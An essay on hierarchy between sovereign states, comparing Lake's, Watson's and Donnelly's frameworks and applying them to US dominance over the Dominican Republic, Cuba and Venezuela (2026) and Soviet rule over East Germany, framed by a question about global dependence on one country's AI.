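# Hierarchy between states short of a world state, and whether dependence on AI could make it global

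## What hierarchy between states means and how it is graded

International hierarchy is a relation in which one sovereign state has authority over some of another's actions. States are legally equal and have no government above them, but in practice a few have told others whom they may ally with, what debts they may take on and which wars they must join. The others have often complied while keeping their flags, embassies and most of their own laws. International relations scholars have names for many such arrangements. In a sphere of influence, a strong state keeps others from aligning with its rivals. In a protectorate, the stronger state largely sets the weaker one's security policy. In an empire, it has even more authority. Scholars disagree about whether these arrangements are degrees of the same relation, and about how much consent a relation needs before it counts as hierarchy. A newer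 question is whether dependence on a single country's artificial intelligence (AI) chips and models could place most states under that country's authority without anyone founding a world government.

### Waltz's dichotomy and the fallacy of division

The modern argument starts from Kenneth Waltz, an American political scientist whose *Theory of International Politics* (1979) set the terms that most later writers use or attack. Waltz held that political systems have one of two ordering principles, hierarchy or anarchy. In a hierarchic system, such as the inside of a state, some offices command and others obey, and bodies such as courts, armies and ministries do different jobs. In an anarchic system, no member has a right to command the others and there is no authority above them, but the system can still be orderly and peaceful for long periods.

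International politics was Waltz's main example of anarchy. No one has a duty to protect a state, so each must provide its own security, and all of them end up performing much the same functions and differ mainly in power. A strong state can bully a weak one, and often does, but Waltz attributed this to unequal capabilities and did not think it made the strong state a ruler.

David Lake, the American political scientist who has done most to revive the study of hierarchy, concedes in *Regional hierarchy* (2009) that it is a truism that the system as a whole has no ruler while there is no world government. But he rejects the inference that every relation within the system must also lack a ruler. That inference commits the fallacy of division, which is to assume that whatever is true of a whole is true of each part. For example, a town may have no single landlord even though every tenant on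 one of its streets pays rent to the same family.

The objection is logically sound, but it shows only that hierarchy between states is possible. A follower of Waltz can accept it and reply that in actual pairs of states there is pressure and bargaining, but neither state rules the other. The dispute therefore depends on what authority is and whether one state can have it over another.

### Legal and relational authority

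Lake defines authority as rightful rule. The ruler has a right to give orders, and the ruled have a duty to comply if they can. That duty gives the ruler a further right to punish refusal. These rights and this duty depend on the ruled collectively accepting that the ruler may rule.

There are two accounts of where such a right comes from. On the formal-legal account, law confers it. Lake's example is Arnold Schwarzenegger, an action-film star who gained all the powers of the governor of California by winning a recall election. The office already existed, and the law gave it to him. If authority can only be acquired this way, hierarchy between states is impossible by definition, because there is no law above states that could appoint one to rule another. Lake objects that scholars have used a definition to settle a question that observation should settle.

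His alternative is relational authority, an exchange in which the leader (Lake usually writes "dominant state") supplies an order that others value. Borrowing from Hedley Bull, a theorist of international society, Lake takes order to include some security against violence, some stability of property and a reasonable expectation that others will keep their promises. In return, the subordinates comply with the demands the leader must make to provide this order, and regard those demands as legitimate. The bargain is an equilibrium in which each side keeps its part because the other does. A leader that never came to its subordinates' aid would lose its right to command them. But it also cannot promise aid without conditions, since a subordinate certain of rescue could pick quarrels and rely on the leader to defend it.

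One objection is that this authority is weak compared with a government's authority over its citizens. In an interview excerpted by the journal *Millennium* (2012), Lake replies that domestic authority is also weaker than it looks, since a constitution has no outside enforcer either and binds the parties only so far as they accept its rules. This is a fair point about constitutions but less so about ordinary citizens, who face police and courts whether or not they accept the rules. In *Embedded authority* (2017), Paul MacDonald agrees with Lake that states exercise authority over one another, but argues that it works very differently from domestic authority, through subtle manipulation and informal practice more than through written law and formal procedure. If MacDonald is right, treaties are a poor guide to who commands whom, and one has to look at what states ask for and what they get.

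In 2009 Lake described the bargain as an exchange between the leader and the citizens of the subordinate state. His later book, *Indirect Rule* (2024), describes an exchange with an allied group within the subordinate, which adopts the policies the leader prefers in return for the leader's support. In a review, the political scientist Benjamin Fordham explains that this support enables a sympathetic elite faction to control the state. He notes that the leader may have to commit substantial resources to keep the faction in power, and that the faction may drag the leader into conflicts it does not want. Michael Zürn, in *Forms of Hierarchy in International Relations*, counts the book among the five most significant theoretical contributions to the field in two decades. But its account fits a little awkwardly with the earlier definition. A faction that governs because a foreign power keeps it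 in office has good reason to call that power's requests legitimate, while its opponents at home have good reason to disagree. When the state complies, the decision may therefore reflect the views of a fairly small number of people.

### Counting commands: Lake's two scales

No ruler has authority over everything, so hierarchy is a matter of degree. Lake proposes to measure it by the number of a subordinate's actions that the leader may legitimately command. Suppose we number a state's possible actions from 1 to *n*, and a leader has authority over actions 1 to 5. These include dealings with third parties, so the leader may order the subordinate not to ally with anyone else, and the subordinate accepts its right to do so. The hierarchy is partial because the subordinate decides actions 6 to *n* for itself. Joining the leader's war is one of these, and the subordinate would regard an order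 to join as illegitimate. If the leader later gains authority over actions 6 to 8, including the right to call the subordinate into a war, the hierarchy has grown.

At zero on the scale, the two states are in anarchy with respect to each other, which textbooks call Westphalian sovereignty. At *n*, the subordinate decides nothing. Lake concludes in the *Millennium* interview that sovereignty is therefore also a matter of degree, and that some recognised states have more of it than others.

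Lake divides the actions into two groups, security and economic, and grades each group on its own scale.

| Extent of the leader's authority | Security scale | Economic scale |
|---|---|---|
| None | Diplomacy: the two states bargain, and either may refuse | Market exchange: they trade on terms that either may refuse |
| Narrow | Sphere of influence: the subordinate may not ally with another great power | Economic zone: the subordinate may not trade freely with another great power |
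| Broad | Protectorate: the leader regulates broad areas of security policy | Dependency: the leader regulates broad areas of economic policy |

Empire has no row of its own because it is a high position on both scales, where the leader directs a wide range of the subordinate's security and economic actions. If the subordinate keeps its legal sovereignty, writers usually call this informal empire. Because the scales are separate, a state can be high on one and low on the other. It could leave its defence wholly to a protector and still trade with whomever it liked, or it could run its own army while foreign officials collected its customs revenue.

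The definition is clear but harder to apply than the numbered example suggests, because actions do not come in natural units. "Choose one's allies" is a single item on the list, yet it probably matters more than fifty items about customs forms. Separating security from economics and ranking the steps by breadth help somewhat, but somebody still has to judge which commands are important. For research purposes, Lake addressed this by building an index from observable signs of subordination. Lake's *Escape from the State of Nature* (2007) used the index and found that subordinate states spend significantly less of their national income on defence.

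### Watson's spectrum

Adam Watson, a British diplomat who became a historian of state systems, had reached a graded view by another route, comparing systems from ancient Sumer onwards. In *The Evolution of International Society*, Watson (1992) doubted that one could draw sharp lines between independent states, suzerain systems and empires. He placed them all on a spectrum between absolute independence and absolute empire, neither of which has ever existed, and for convenience divided it into independence, hegemony, dominion and empire.

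Independent states keep the final say over their external and internal decisions, though alliances and the pressures of living among other states narrow their choices. Under hegemony, some power can "lay down the law" about relations between states while leaving them to govern themselves at home. Under dominion, the leading power also determines part of their internal government, but they remain separate states with some control of their affairs. Watson's examples of dominion are Herod's kingdom under the emperor Augustus, the Indian princes under the British, and eastern Europe under the Soviet Union. Empire is direct administration from the centre.

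Watson discusses suzerainty between hegemony and dominion but calls it a vaguer concept, though summaries of his work often list it as a fifth step. In international law the word usually means political control of one state by another. In many historical settings it means a shadowy overlordship that amounted to very little, and some scholars reserve it for systems whose members regard hegemony as legitimate. The term therefore describes the members' attitude at least as much as the extent of the leader's power, so it does not fit neatly on a scale of that power.

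Watson and Lake would sometimes rank two relations differently. Watson draws his main line between external and internal affairs, so a power that picks another state's finance minister exercises dominion, even if it asks for nothing else. On Lake's count, the same power might rank below one that issues twenty instructions about foreign policy and none about the cabinet. Watson's line matches a concern of governments, which resent intervention at home most. Lake's count is better suited to economic relations, where external and internal policy are hard to separate. A rule about who may buy a component is a trade rule, but it may also decide which industries a country can have.

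The two also differ on who can lead. For Lake the relation always has one leader and one subordinate, while Watson deliberately allows a group of powers to hold a hegemony together, as the five great European powers did after 1815. In a 2002 lecture he described hegemony as a material condition that lets one or several great powers apply such pressures and inducements that most other states lose some freedom of action "de facto, though not de jure". Nassef Adiong (2011), in *Essays on English School of International Relations*, quotes the passage and objects to "though not de jure". Adiong argues that hegemons try to turn the consent they have won into institutions, and that the loss of freedom then becomes legal as well. That seems right for any leader that writes its demands into treaties or licences.

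Two of Watson's other ideas concern how far a hierarchy can spread. He asks whether empires usually have a core of direct administration, surrounded by layers of dominion and then hegemony, with states beyond the centre's influence furthest out. On this view, a single leader can have many different relations at once, which labels like "an empire" or "a sphere of influence" hide. He also compares systems of states to a pendulum and asks whether they tend to swing back from both extremes towards a midpoint between hegemony and dominion. Order brings peace and prosperity, which draw states towards a leader, but it also brings constraints, which make them want more independence.

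### Donnelly's case for several types

Jack Donnelly, another American theorist, thinks the trouble lies in treating anarchy and hierarchy as opposites. His article *Sovereign Inequalities and Hierarchy in Anarchy* (2006) argues for studying "hierarchy in anarchy" instead of choosing between the two. A reader's notes on Donnelly (2008), which quote the article at length, record that he criticizes even Lake for equating anarchy with the full sovereignty of all members in a 2001 work. Donnelly thinks anarchy does not require every state to be fully sovereign, since a world with no government over it can contain great powers with special rights, outlaw states with fewer rights than others, and semi-sovereign states whose finances foreigners control.

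The meaning of "anarchy" gives him some support. In *The Elephant in the Room of International Relations*, Daase, Deitelhoff and Witt quote Donnelly's point that anarchy means the lack of a ruler, and that this lack has no logical connection with ranking or a division of roles among the members. They conclude that hierarchies in the loose sense qualify international anarchy but do not refute it.

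Donnelly offers ten models rather than a scale. They are balance of power, protection or guarantee, concert, collective security, hegemony, dominion, empire, pluralistic security, common security and amalgamated security. Some of these would fit on Lake's security scale or Watson's spectrum, but others, such as concert and collective security, would not. In a concert, several great powers jointly manage the affairs of the rest, while in collective security, all members undertake to act together against an aggressor. It is hard to say whether either is more hierarchical than a guarantee that one strong state gives to one weak one, because that depends on who has promised what to whom.

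Donnelly applies the models to the United States and calls it a colossus, rather than an empire, at the time of the Iraq war. In his view, the invasion was self-help by the strongest state, acting without any special right that others recognised. He reads the American prison camp at Guantánamo in the same way. "Empires set the rules", he writes, and have no need to press implausible legal exemptions that almost everyone rejects. He also thinks that a state that cannot obtain even grudging acquiescence from its main allies is not much of a hegemon. That verdict is open to dispute, since a leader may fail to win assent on one matter and still command on many others. But the test of acquiescence is useful because it separates what a state can do by itself from what it can get others to do.

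When comparing cases, Lake's scales show whether a leader's authority has grown or shrunk, which a list of types cannot do. Donnelly's list shows that two relations with the same score may follow quite different rules, and so may break down in different ways.

### Authority, control and rank

Much of the recent literature uses "hierarchy" far more broadly than Lake does. Daase and colleagues distinguish a narrow approach, which treats hierarchy as a contract between a leader and a subordinate, from a broad one, which treats it as any durable structure of inequality. Writers in the broad camp deny that states ever bargained over their positions. They argue that states enter a world that racism, imperial history, the spread of European law and the distribution of wealth have already ranked, and that this ranking even determines who counts as a legitimate actor. *Hierarchies in World Politics*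 (Bially Mattern and Zarakol 2016) extends the idea to hierarchies among other kinds of actors and among actors of different kinds.

The broad sense of hierarchy captures real differences between states, including reasons why some can offer protection and others need it. But it is too loose to measure who commands whom. Luxembourg, for example, ranks near the top of countries by income per person but does not command other states. This inquiry needs MacDonald's narrower definition, under which hierarchy is more than inequality or stratification and exists only where a dominant actor has authority and exercises at least "some modicum of control" over a subordinate.

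The narrow sense has a weakness too, because it relies on consent. Daase and colleagues doubt that voluntary agreement and legitimacy are widespread enough in international politics to support a general concept. MacDonald finds a similar doubt in Lake's own earlier work on the costs of hierarchy, where Lake allows that negotiated hierarchies may be almost prohibitively expensive for the leader and ends up stressing coercion by technologically superior powers. Watson distinguished legitimacy, which he defined as the acceptance of a right to be obeyed, from the power to coerce, and left open whether a hegemony or a dominion needs legitimacy to succeed.

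*Authority* is a right to command that the subordinate accepts. *Control* is the ability to make another state comply, whether or not it accepts that right. Suppose a large state tells a small one to cancel a contract with a rival's firm. The large state has authority if the small one cancels because it thinks its protector may fairly ask this, and control if the small one cancels only because it would otherwise lose its fuel supply. The two cases look the same from outside until the threat weakens or another fuel supplier turns up. After that, the small state tends to keep complying only if it accepts the large state's right to command. Most real cases mix authority and control, and governments have reasons to misdescribe them. Dominant states like to call their subordinates willing, and a government that has given way under pressure may prefer to say that it agreed all along.

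### Hierarchy on a world scale

Lake's scales measure the depth of a hierarchy between two states but not its breadth, meaning how many states are under the same leader. A world state would be the extreme of both, a single government with a monopoly on legitimate force over the whole world. This definition extends the sociologist Max Weber's definition of the state from one territory to the whole world. Today's countries would become provinces. They might keep wide powers, as the members of a federation do, but none could lawfully wage war or refuse to follow the central government's laws.

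The philosopher Nick Bostrom's term *singleton* is broader. A singleton is a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, able to ward off threats to its supremacy and settle the major questions within its domain. A world state with real power would be a singleton. A dictatorship, or an alliance that acted as a single agency, might also be one, because the agency that makes the final decisions need not be a state.

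A global hierarchy without a world government would need a single leader, with nearly all other states subordinate to it on important matters. A world in which every state followed one country's aviation codes but set its own policy on war, money and industry would not qualify. The subordinate states would also have to lack an adequate outside option, meaning something to turn to if they left the leader or it cut them off. They would still be sovereign in law, with their own armies and courts, and would take no orders on many subjects. Whether such an order was also a singleton would depend on how far up the list of actions the leader's commands reached, and on whether the leader could stop a challenger from rising.

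Lake's theory is harder to apply to a global hierarchy because it depends on subordinates having outside options. They can hold the leader to the bargain by withdrawing their acceptance and seeking protection elsewhere, or doing without it. If they have no alternative, their compliance no longer shows that they think the leader has a right to command. Authority therefore becomes harder to distinguish from control as a hierarchy comes closer to covering the world. The middle steps of Lake's scales would change as well. Spheres of influence and economic zones both prohibit subordinates from dealing with other great powers. With no rival great power left, there would be little to prohibit, and the leader would show its authority mainly through what it could make others do.

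Four questions make it possible to compare cases as different as a customs treaty and a ban on selling chips. The first is what the leader can command. The evidence is specific orders and what followed them, and Watson's distinction between foreign and domestic affairs is worth recording alongside Lake's count. The second is why other states comply. They may value the leader's protection, fear its penalties, share its aims, or have rulers who owe their offices to it. Orders that went against a subordinate's interests are the best evidence, because a state that does what it already wanted to do is not necessarily obeying. The third is what a subordinate would lose by leaving. That depends on its alternatives as much as on any punishment, and it can change quickly when a rival supplier appears. The fourth is how many states the hierarchy covers. This needs a separate answer for each kind of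 command, because a leader may direct the whole foreign policy of three small neighbours while holding one narrow veto over a hundred and fifty other states.

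## The United States in the Caribbean and Central America: protectorates and a sphere of influence

The United States has sometimes commanded its southern neighbours on a single point of foreign policy and sometimes on nearly everything a government does. The Dominican Republic experienced most of that range between 1905 and 1966, so it is a good case for studying which decisions moved to Washington and why Dominicans complied or refused.

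### The Dominican Republic from 1905 to 1966

Britain, Germany and Italy blockaded Venezuela in 1902 over unpaid claims, and by 1904 the Dominican government was also failing to pay its European creditors. President Theodore Roosevelt wanted to keep European warships out of the Caribbean, so in 1905 American officials took over the Dominican customs houses, an arrangement known as a customs receivership. They collected the import duties, passed 45 per cent to the Dominican government and set the rest aside for creditors. A treaty of 1907 formalised the receivership and barred the Dominican government from adding to its debt without American consent.

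Dominicans kept control of the presidency, the congress, the courts, the army and the spending of the 45 per cent. By Lake's count, Washington had gained only two or three commands. But customs houses were the main source of state income at the time (Stuenkel and Feinberg 2026, *The U.S. Plan for Venezuela Has a Precedent. It’s Not Good*), so these commands affected how much a Dominican government could spend on anything.

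The receivership reorganised the foreign debt and brought some short-term order to the finances. American officials hoped that honest collection would raise revenue, that higher revenue would make borrowing cheaper, and that a solvent government would be a stable one. Solvency did not bring stability because, as Stuenkel and Feinberg explain, Dominican factions found other sources of money and the country remained politically divided. The United States also supervised the finances of Cuba, Haiti, Nicaragua and Panama in these decades, and on average such supervision brought no sustained rise in public revenue.

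By 1916 there was armed conflict again, and Washington also asked for an American to control spending and for American officers to command a new police force. The Dominican president refused. American marines had already landed, the customs receiver withheld the government's revenue, and in November a US Navy captain proclaimed a military government. American officers ruled by decree, suspended the congress and censored the press. They also ran the ministries, because the Dominican ministers would not serve under them. Dominican courts still heard ordinary cases, and the occupiers maintained in their proclamation that the republic remained sovereign. In Watson's terms this was empire, since the centre administered the country directly, although the occupiers said from the start that it would be temporary. They handed over to a Dominican provisional government in October 1922, and the last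 troops left in 1924, but the customs receivership continued.

The intervention of 1965 was much narrower. Juan Bosch, a left-leaning writer, had won the presidential election of 1962, and the army had overthrown him a year later. In April 1965 a group of officers and civilians rebelled to bring him back, and President Lyndon Johnson sent in more than 20,000 troops. Lake says the purpose was to restore stability and keep possibly leftist forces from power. The United States made one main decision, that the rebels would not win, and then had a large say in who would lead a provisional government. Dominicans kept running the ministries. In 1966 they voted in an election that Bosch lost, and the troops left that year. By Lake's count, this intervention would rank far below the occupation and perhaps below the receivership. Watson would probably rank it above the receivership, because choosing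 who may govern intrudes on a state's internal affairs in a way that collecting its customs duties does not.

### Approval by neighbouring states

Lake is most interested in how neighbouring states reacted to the 1965 landing. Within days, the Organization of American States (OAS), the hemisphere's regional body, voted to create an Inter-American Peace Force. Some weeks later the American operation became a multilateral mission under a Brazilian commander. The Latin American contingent never reached 14 per cent of the size of the American one, so its military value was slight.

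Lake counts the vote as evidence of authority because he thinks a group confers authority, and no ruler can have it over a single subject alone. A government may punish a thief who rejects its laws because enough other citizens accept them. Lake applies the same argument to the states of a region. If enough of them accept that the leading state may keep order, it can use force against a state that does not, and the others will treat this as enforcement rather than aggression. On this view, the United States could have authority in the Dominican Republic even if most Dominicans denied it. Lake reads the 1983 invasion of Grenada the same way, since members of the Organization of Eastern Caribbean States approved it and took part.

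Neighbours have practical reasons to approve. A leader that deters a threat to one state often makes nearby states safer too. It can also threaten to side with a loyal state in any quarrel with a disloyal neighbour. Protecting a second state costs much less than protecting the first, because ships, aircraft and bases can serve a whole region. Panama has the top score on Lake's index of security hierarchy, and the United States used its bases there to overthrow the country's ruler in 1989 and to train and resupply rebels in Nicaragua. Lake concludes that hierarchies tend to spread across a region once they have begun, and that the United States has at least some authority over nearly every country in its hemisphere.

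The 1965 vote is weaker evidence than this argument needs. It came after the troops had landed and passed by 14 votes to 5, exactly the two-thirds required. One of the 14 came from the delegate of a Dominican government that had already collapsed. Lake also writes in the same article that the OAS has largely been an instrument of the United States. If so, its approval partly reflects the power it is supposed to justify. Still, five governments, including Mexico's and Chile's, voted against, so governments could refuse, and the votes in favor are still some evidence.

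### What leaving cost Cuba

Cuba had been at least as subordinate as the Dominican Republic. Until 1934 a treaty gave the United States a right to intervene there, and an American provisional government took over in 1906 after a disputed election and ran the island for more than two years. Fidel Castro's government, which took power in 1959, seized American property and turned to the Soviet Union for oil, arms and a market for its sugar. The United States stopped buying Cuban sugar, backed a failed invasion by exiles in 1961 and imposed an embargo in 1962.

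Other states in the region joined the United States in punishing Cuba. In 1962 the OAS declared Marxism-Leninism incompatible with the inter-American system, with only Cuba voting against, and it unanimously backed the naval quarantine during the missile crisis that October. In 1964 it ordered its members to break off diplomatic relations with Cuba and all trade except in food and medicine. Lake describes these votes as support for disciplining Cuba after it rejected the American "informal empire". Mexico never broke off relations, however, and the OAS lifted the mandatory sanctions in 1975. The United States kept its own sanctions long after most of the region had stopped taking part, and when it tightened them from 1981 the OAS did not follow.

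Cuba could withstand its break with the United States because Soviet trade and aid replaced much of what it had lost. When that support ended, Cuba's economy shrank by about a third in the early 1990s. Venezuela later became a second patron. Hugo Chávez, its president from 1999 to 2013, supplied the Cuban government with subsidised oil, according to the Congressional Research Service briefing *Venezuela’s Post-Maduro Political Transition and U.S. Policy* (2026). Cuba was still losing suppliers to American pressure more than sixty years after the break. In January 2026, days after American forces had captured Chávez's successor, President Donald Trump said that no more Venezuelan oil would go to Cuba. The US Treasury then allowed Venezuelan oil to be resold to Cuba, but only to its private sector.

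### A rung on the scale or a set of practices

When most people talk about an American sphere of influence, they have in mind keeping Soviet missiles out of Cuba and European gunboats out of Santo Domingo. Scholars disagree about what kind of thing a sphere is. Lake places it low on the security scale, below a protectorate. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, quoted in a paper from the think tank Defense Priorities, also placed it on a scale, with more control than the leader of an alliance has and less than an imperial or colonial ruler has.

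Jackson (2019), in *Understanding spheres of influence in international politics*, treats a sphere of influence as a pair of practices, control and exclusion, rather than a separate form of hierarchy. The leading state controls what weaker states do and excludes rival powers from them. An empire, a hegemonic order or an alliance may involve both practices, and each is then also a sphere of influence. The useful question is how far control and exclusion define a given relationship. Jackson adds that people who use the term rarely specify what they mean by either practice, and that the main theories of international relations explain control and exclusion very differently, each with some plausible evidence.

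The Dominican case favours Jackson's account. Washington's control over the country rose and fell, but it kept excluding European powers, and was at least as determined to do so during the occupation as before it. If a sphere were a step on a scale of control, the country would have left the American sphere in 1916, when control rose past the upper limit, and re-entered it when American rule ended. But on Jackson's account, calling a country part of a sphere reveals little about how much of its government it still runs. Lake's scales show that better, so the two approaches suit different questions and can be used together.

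### Force or consent

A sceptic could point to force at nearly every step of this history. Roosevelt's navy backed the receivership. The Dominican president who refused American terms in 1916 lost his revenue and then his office. In Haiti, where an American adviser had final authority over the budget, peasants rebelled in 1919. If these states had accepted an American right to command, it is hard to see why the United States had to occupy them for years.

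Lake replies that authority has always included a right to punish. Police use force too, and an arrest does not show that a government lacks authority. For Lake, punishment is an exercise of authority if enough of the other states accept it, and he cites the political theorist Richard Flathman's argument that coercion cannot last without substantial agreement of this kind. Lake also infers that a government has tacitly accepted the leader's influence if it could have found other allies or trading partners but for decades did not.

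The reply has some force for 1965, when there was a vote to point to, but little for 1916, when no regional body endorsed the occupation and Washington could not find Dominican ministers willing to serve. The inference from behaviour is also weak in the Caribbean, because a small country beside a very large market may trade with it for lack of a better option.

Lake partly retreats from this position in his later work. In the slides for *How to Run an Empire* (Lake 2020), he compares Adolfo Díaz, twice president of Nicaragua in the years of American intervention, with Konrad Adenauer, the first chancellor of West Germany. Both led local groups allied with the United States. Lake now argues that when such a group is small, rule through it will be autocratic and the hierarchy illegitimate. Fordham adds that one reason for the resulting hostility is that American support leaves the opposing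 faction worse off than it would otherwise have been. This is a more convincing account of the Caribbean, but it is hard to reconcile with Lake's definition of authority as rightful rule, because most people in an illegitimate hierarchy do not accept the leader's right to command, which makes it much closer to control. Force and the interests of a few local allies seem to explain the receiverships and occupations better than consent does, and consent among the neighbours mainly made force easier to use.

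### Venezuela since January 2026

On 3 January 2026 American special forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas and flew him to New York to face drug-trafficking and other charges. The raid killed about 80 people, according to The Week's *Neocolonialism in Caracas* (2026), and the next day Trump announced that "we're in charge". The United States backed Maduro's vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, as acting president rather than installing an occupation government, and passed over Edmundo González, whom the State Department had called the rightful winner of the 2024 election.

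Washington's strongest control over Venezuela is financial. The US government works with trading companies to sell Venezuela's oil and pays the proceeds into accounts it controls. Roxanna Vigil, a former sanctions adviser at the US Treasury, estimates in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Took Over Venezuela’s Oil Industry* that oil worth about $8 billion passed through this system in its first four months. To receive its share, Venezuela has agreed to submit a monthly budget request to the State Department. The two governments have also agreed on prohibited uses of the money, such as payments to Iran and China, according to the Congressional Research Service. These controls go further than the Dominican receivership, which let the government spend its 45 per cent as it liked. The American budget adviser in Haiti is a closer precedent.

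An agreement of August 2026 extends American influence to Venezuela's oil reserves. Rodríguez granted a private company, North American Blue Energy Partners, 100-year rights to 17 fields with about 65 billion barrels of proven reserves, roughly a fifth of the national total. Binkley (2026), in *Days after Trump announces Venezuela oil deal, White House fills in some*, reports that the Pentagon will own 35 per cent of the company, that the United States may buy a fifth of the output at cost, and that many of the fields had belonged to Russian or Chinese firms. The US government can also veto any appointment to the company's board, according to Xinhua's *U.S. releases details of its oil deal with Venezuela* (2026). The contract gives the United States control while excluding other powers, and its term would bind Venezuelan governments for generations.

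The picture is less complete in foreign and military policy. American pressure has rolled back Venezuela's ties with Cuba and Iran. Armas, Sequera and Stewart (2026) report in *Hegseth, in Caracas, announces US-Venezuela military partnership agreement* that the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, visited Caracas in November and announced an agreement on military cooperation. By early December Washington was saying that the Venezuelan armed forces were meeting all its demands, and it was preparing further agreements, according to SurySur's *Nuevos acuerdos para "normalizar" la presencia militar de EEUU en Venezuela* (2026). Washington's claim may be exaggerated, since it is the stronger party's description of the relationship.

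Rodríguez has kept a good deal of power at home. The Congressional Research Service reports that she has removed some Maduro loyalists and kept others, including an interior minister whom American prosecutors have indicted. She chose a defence minister who is under American sanctions. In August her government still held about 382 political prisoners, and laws restricting the press remained in force. But it is hard to tell whether Washington cannot control these matters or has not tried to. It has intervened in domestic politics when it wanted to. American pressure apparently helped to bring about an amnesty law, and IPS Journal reports that Washington chose the opposition's chief negotiator for talks on a political transition.

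Several writers call this a protectorate. IPS Journal calls it a new form of protectorate, in which Venezuela remains formally sovereign but the United States has the final say on all strategic decisions. The foreign policy analyst Daniel DePetris uses the word in a title, *Welcome to Venezuela, American protectorate* (2026). *Venezuela As US Protectorate* (Rangel, 2026) described the protectorate in February as still "uncompleted", and Brookings used the term in a heading with a question mark. These writers are mostly policy analysts and commentators, and academics have tended to choose other words. The historian Greg Grandin, quoted in Truthout's *Venezuela’s Interim Government Agrees to Submit Monthly Budget to Trump Admin* (2026), uses the term "vassal state". Stuenkel and Feinberg prefer to compare the arrangement with the fiscal receiverships, which they say were not formal protectorates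 but often worked like them.

On Lake's scales, Venezuela most clearly fits dependency, the economic counterpart of a protectorate, because Washington's broadest commands concern oil, revenue and spending. If the new military agreements also hand over much of Venezuela's security policy, it is a protectorate in the strict sense too, and informal empire would be the more accurate term. Watson would probably have called the relationship dominion from the first week, when Washington decided who would be president.

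Rodríguez complies partly out of fear. Trump reportedly warned her that she would suffer a worse fate than Maduro if she did not cooperate. She has also gained from cooperating, since the United States has recognised her government, lifted its personal sanctions on her and issued licences that let companies do business in Venezuela. Washington can revoke those licences at any time, as Vigil notes, and breaking with it would also put the oil money at risk. Rodríguez is an unusual ally by the standards of *Indirect Rule*, because her party spent a quarter of a century denouncing the United States and changed its policies only after a raid on the capital.

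It is harder to tell what ordinary Venezuelans think. In a July poll that IPS Journal cites, 40 per cent said nothing had changed since Maduro's capture, 24 per cent saw an improvement and 24 per cent saw a decline. Some trade unions have demonstrated for higher wages outside the American embassy instead of the labour ministry. They evidently think Washington makes the decisions, but they may not think it has the right to.

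## East Germany under the Soviet Union: informal empire

Delcy Rodríguez has governed Venezuela with American support for less than a year, whereas the leaders of East Germany (the German Democratic Republic) relied on the Soviet Union for four decades. That was long enough for the relationship to affect what they wanted as well as what they dared to do. *Hierarchy under anarchy* (1995), by Alexander Wendt and Daniel Friedheim, studies that effect. In 1996 Lake published a rival explanation, in which the Soviet Union chose informal empire because it was the least burdensome way to stop its neighbours from defecting.

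### Legal sovereignty and Soviet control

The Soviet occupation zone became a state in October 1949. Moscow declared it sovereign in 1954, and it later acquired its own army and, in 1973, a seat in the United Nations. In a book version of their study, Wendt and Friedheim describe sovereignty as a set of rights that a state has because others recognise them. Stronger states may limit how it uses those rights in practice, so a state can be both sovereign and subordinate. East Germany needed Soviet help even to win recognition. West Germany treated recognising East Germany as an unfriendly act, so for two decades few governments outside the communist world did it.

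The Soviet Union kept more than 300,000 soldiers in East Germany, far more than the country had in its own army. A Soviet officer always commanded the Warsaw Pact, the alliance to which the East German forces belonged. The ruling Socialist Unity Party (SED) took its general line from the Communist Party in Moscow. Walter Ulbricht, who led the SED from 1950 to 1971, had spent the war in exile in the Soviet Union and returned in 1945 with a group that Moscow had chosen.

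Moscow also had a decisive say in who led the party. Ulbricht's economic experiments and independent ideas about West Germany had irritated both Moscow and most members of his Politburo, the party's top committee. Although the party's rules allowed its leaders to replace him without asking anyone abroad, in January 1971 these members wrote to the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, to ask for help in removing him. Ulbricht resigned in May, and Erich Honecker, Brezhnev's preferred candidate, took over.

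Honecker planned to visit West Germany in 1984, but Soviet leaders objected at a meeting in Moscow that August, and he put the trip off until 1987. His compliance is better evidence of Soviet command than the many occasions when the two governments agreed, because he plainly wanted to go.

East German leaders had some influence over Soviet policy. About 2.7 million people left the country between 1949 and 1961, many of them through Berlin, and Ulbricht pressed the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to let him close the border there. Ulbricht could not build the Berlin Wall without Soviet permission, and Khrushchev hesitated for a long time before agreeing in the summer of 1961.

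Moscow therefore controlled East Germany's alliances, its political system, the outline of its economy and the limits of its dealings with West Germany. Local officials ran the schools, courts, police and factories. The relationship was an informal empire because it was high on both of Lake's scales and East Germany kept its legal sovereignty.

Adomeit (2016), in *Imperial Overstretch*, describes the Soviet empire as three concentric rings. The inner ring was the Soviet Union's own 15 republics, the middle ring was the six other Warsaw Pact countries, and the outer ring was more distant allies and dependencies such as Cuba and Ethiopia. Adomeit considers East Germany the most exposed and most important member of the middle ring.

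### How dependence shaped the rulers' interests

Wendt and Friedheim propose that, in relationships of this kind, a structure of authority reaching across a border can shape the subordinate state's identity and interests. Their approach is a form of constructivism, which treats identities and interests as products of social relations. They reject two common assumptions, that authority cannot exist between sovereign states and that each state decides for itself what its interests are. They call the first materialism and the second rationalism.

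In East Germany the process began with rulers who had little support at home. In October 1946, in the last free election across the whole of Berlin before 1990, the SED won just under 20 per cent of the vote. A party this weak needed Soviet troops more than its citizens' approval. It promoted officials who accepted the Soviet connection, sent many of them to study in the Soviet Union and copied Soviet institutions. Loyalty to Moscow gradually became part of the official definition of the state, and from 1974 the constitution described the alliance with the Soviet Union as permanent and irrevocable. By then the people in charge saw keeping the Soviet connection as the national interest, so it makes little sense to think of Soviet pressure as suppressing a separate East German interest.

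The division of Germany deepened East Germany's dependence on the Soviet Union. Polish communists could imagine their country outside the Soviet bloc, but East German communists could hardly imagine a second German state that was not socialist. In August 1989 Otto Reinhold, a prominent party theorist, asked what reason a capitalist East Germany would have to exist beside a capitalist West Germany. Romania's rulers, by contrast, could appeal to nationalism. Soviet troops left Romania in 1958, and ten years later Nicolae Ceaușescu won popularity at home by condemning the Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia. East Germany's ruling party, the SED, could not use German nationalism in the same way because it encouraged reunification.

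West Germany was therefore an excellent outside option for East German citizens, since any of them who got across the border could claim West German citizenship. It was a terrible option for their rulers, because a leader who tried to take the whole country over to the West would probably have lost both his office and the state.

This makes the identity argument plausible but hard to prove. Officials who expected to lose everything without Soviet troops had good reason to obey Moscow whether or not they shared its outlook. Constitutions and party speeches do not show which officials were sincere, since frightened ones would have written much the same things. Better evidence would be a leader who stayed loyal when he would have gained from disloyalty, but East German leaders seldom had that choice.

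### The uprising of 1953

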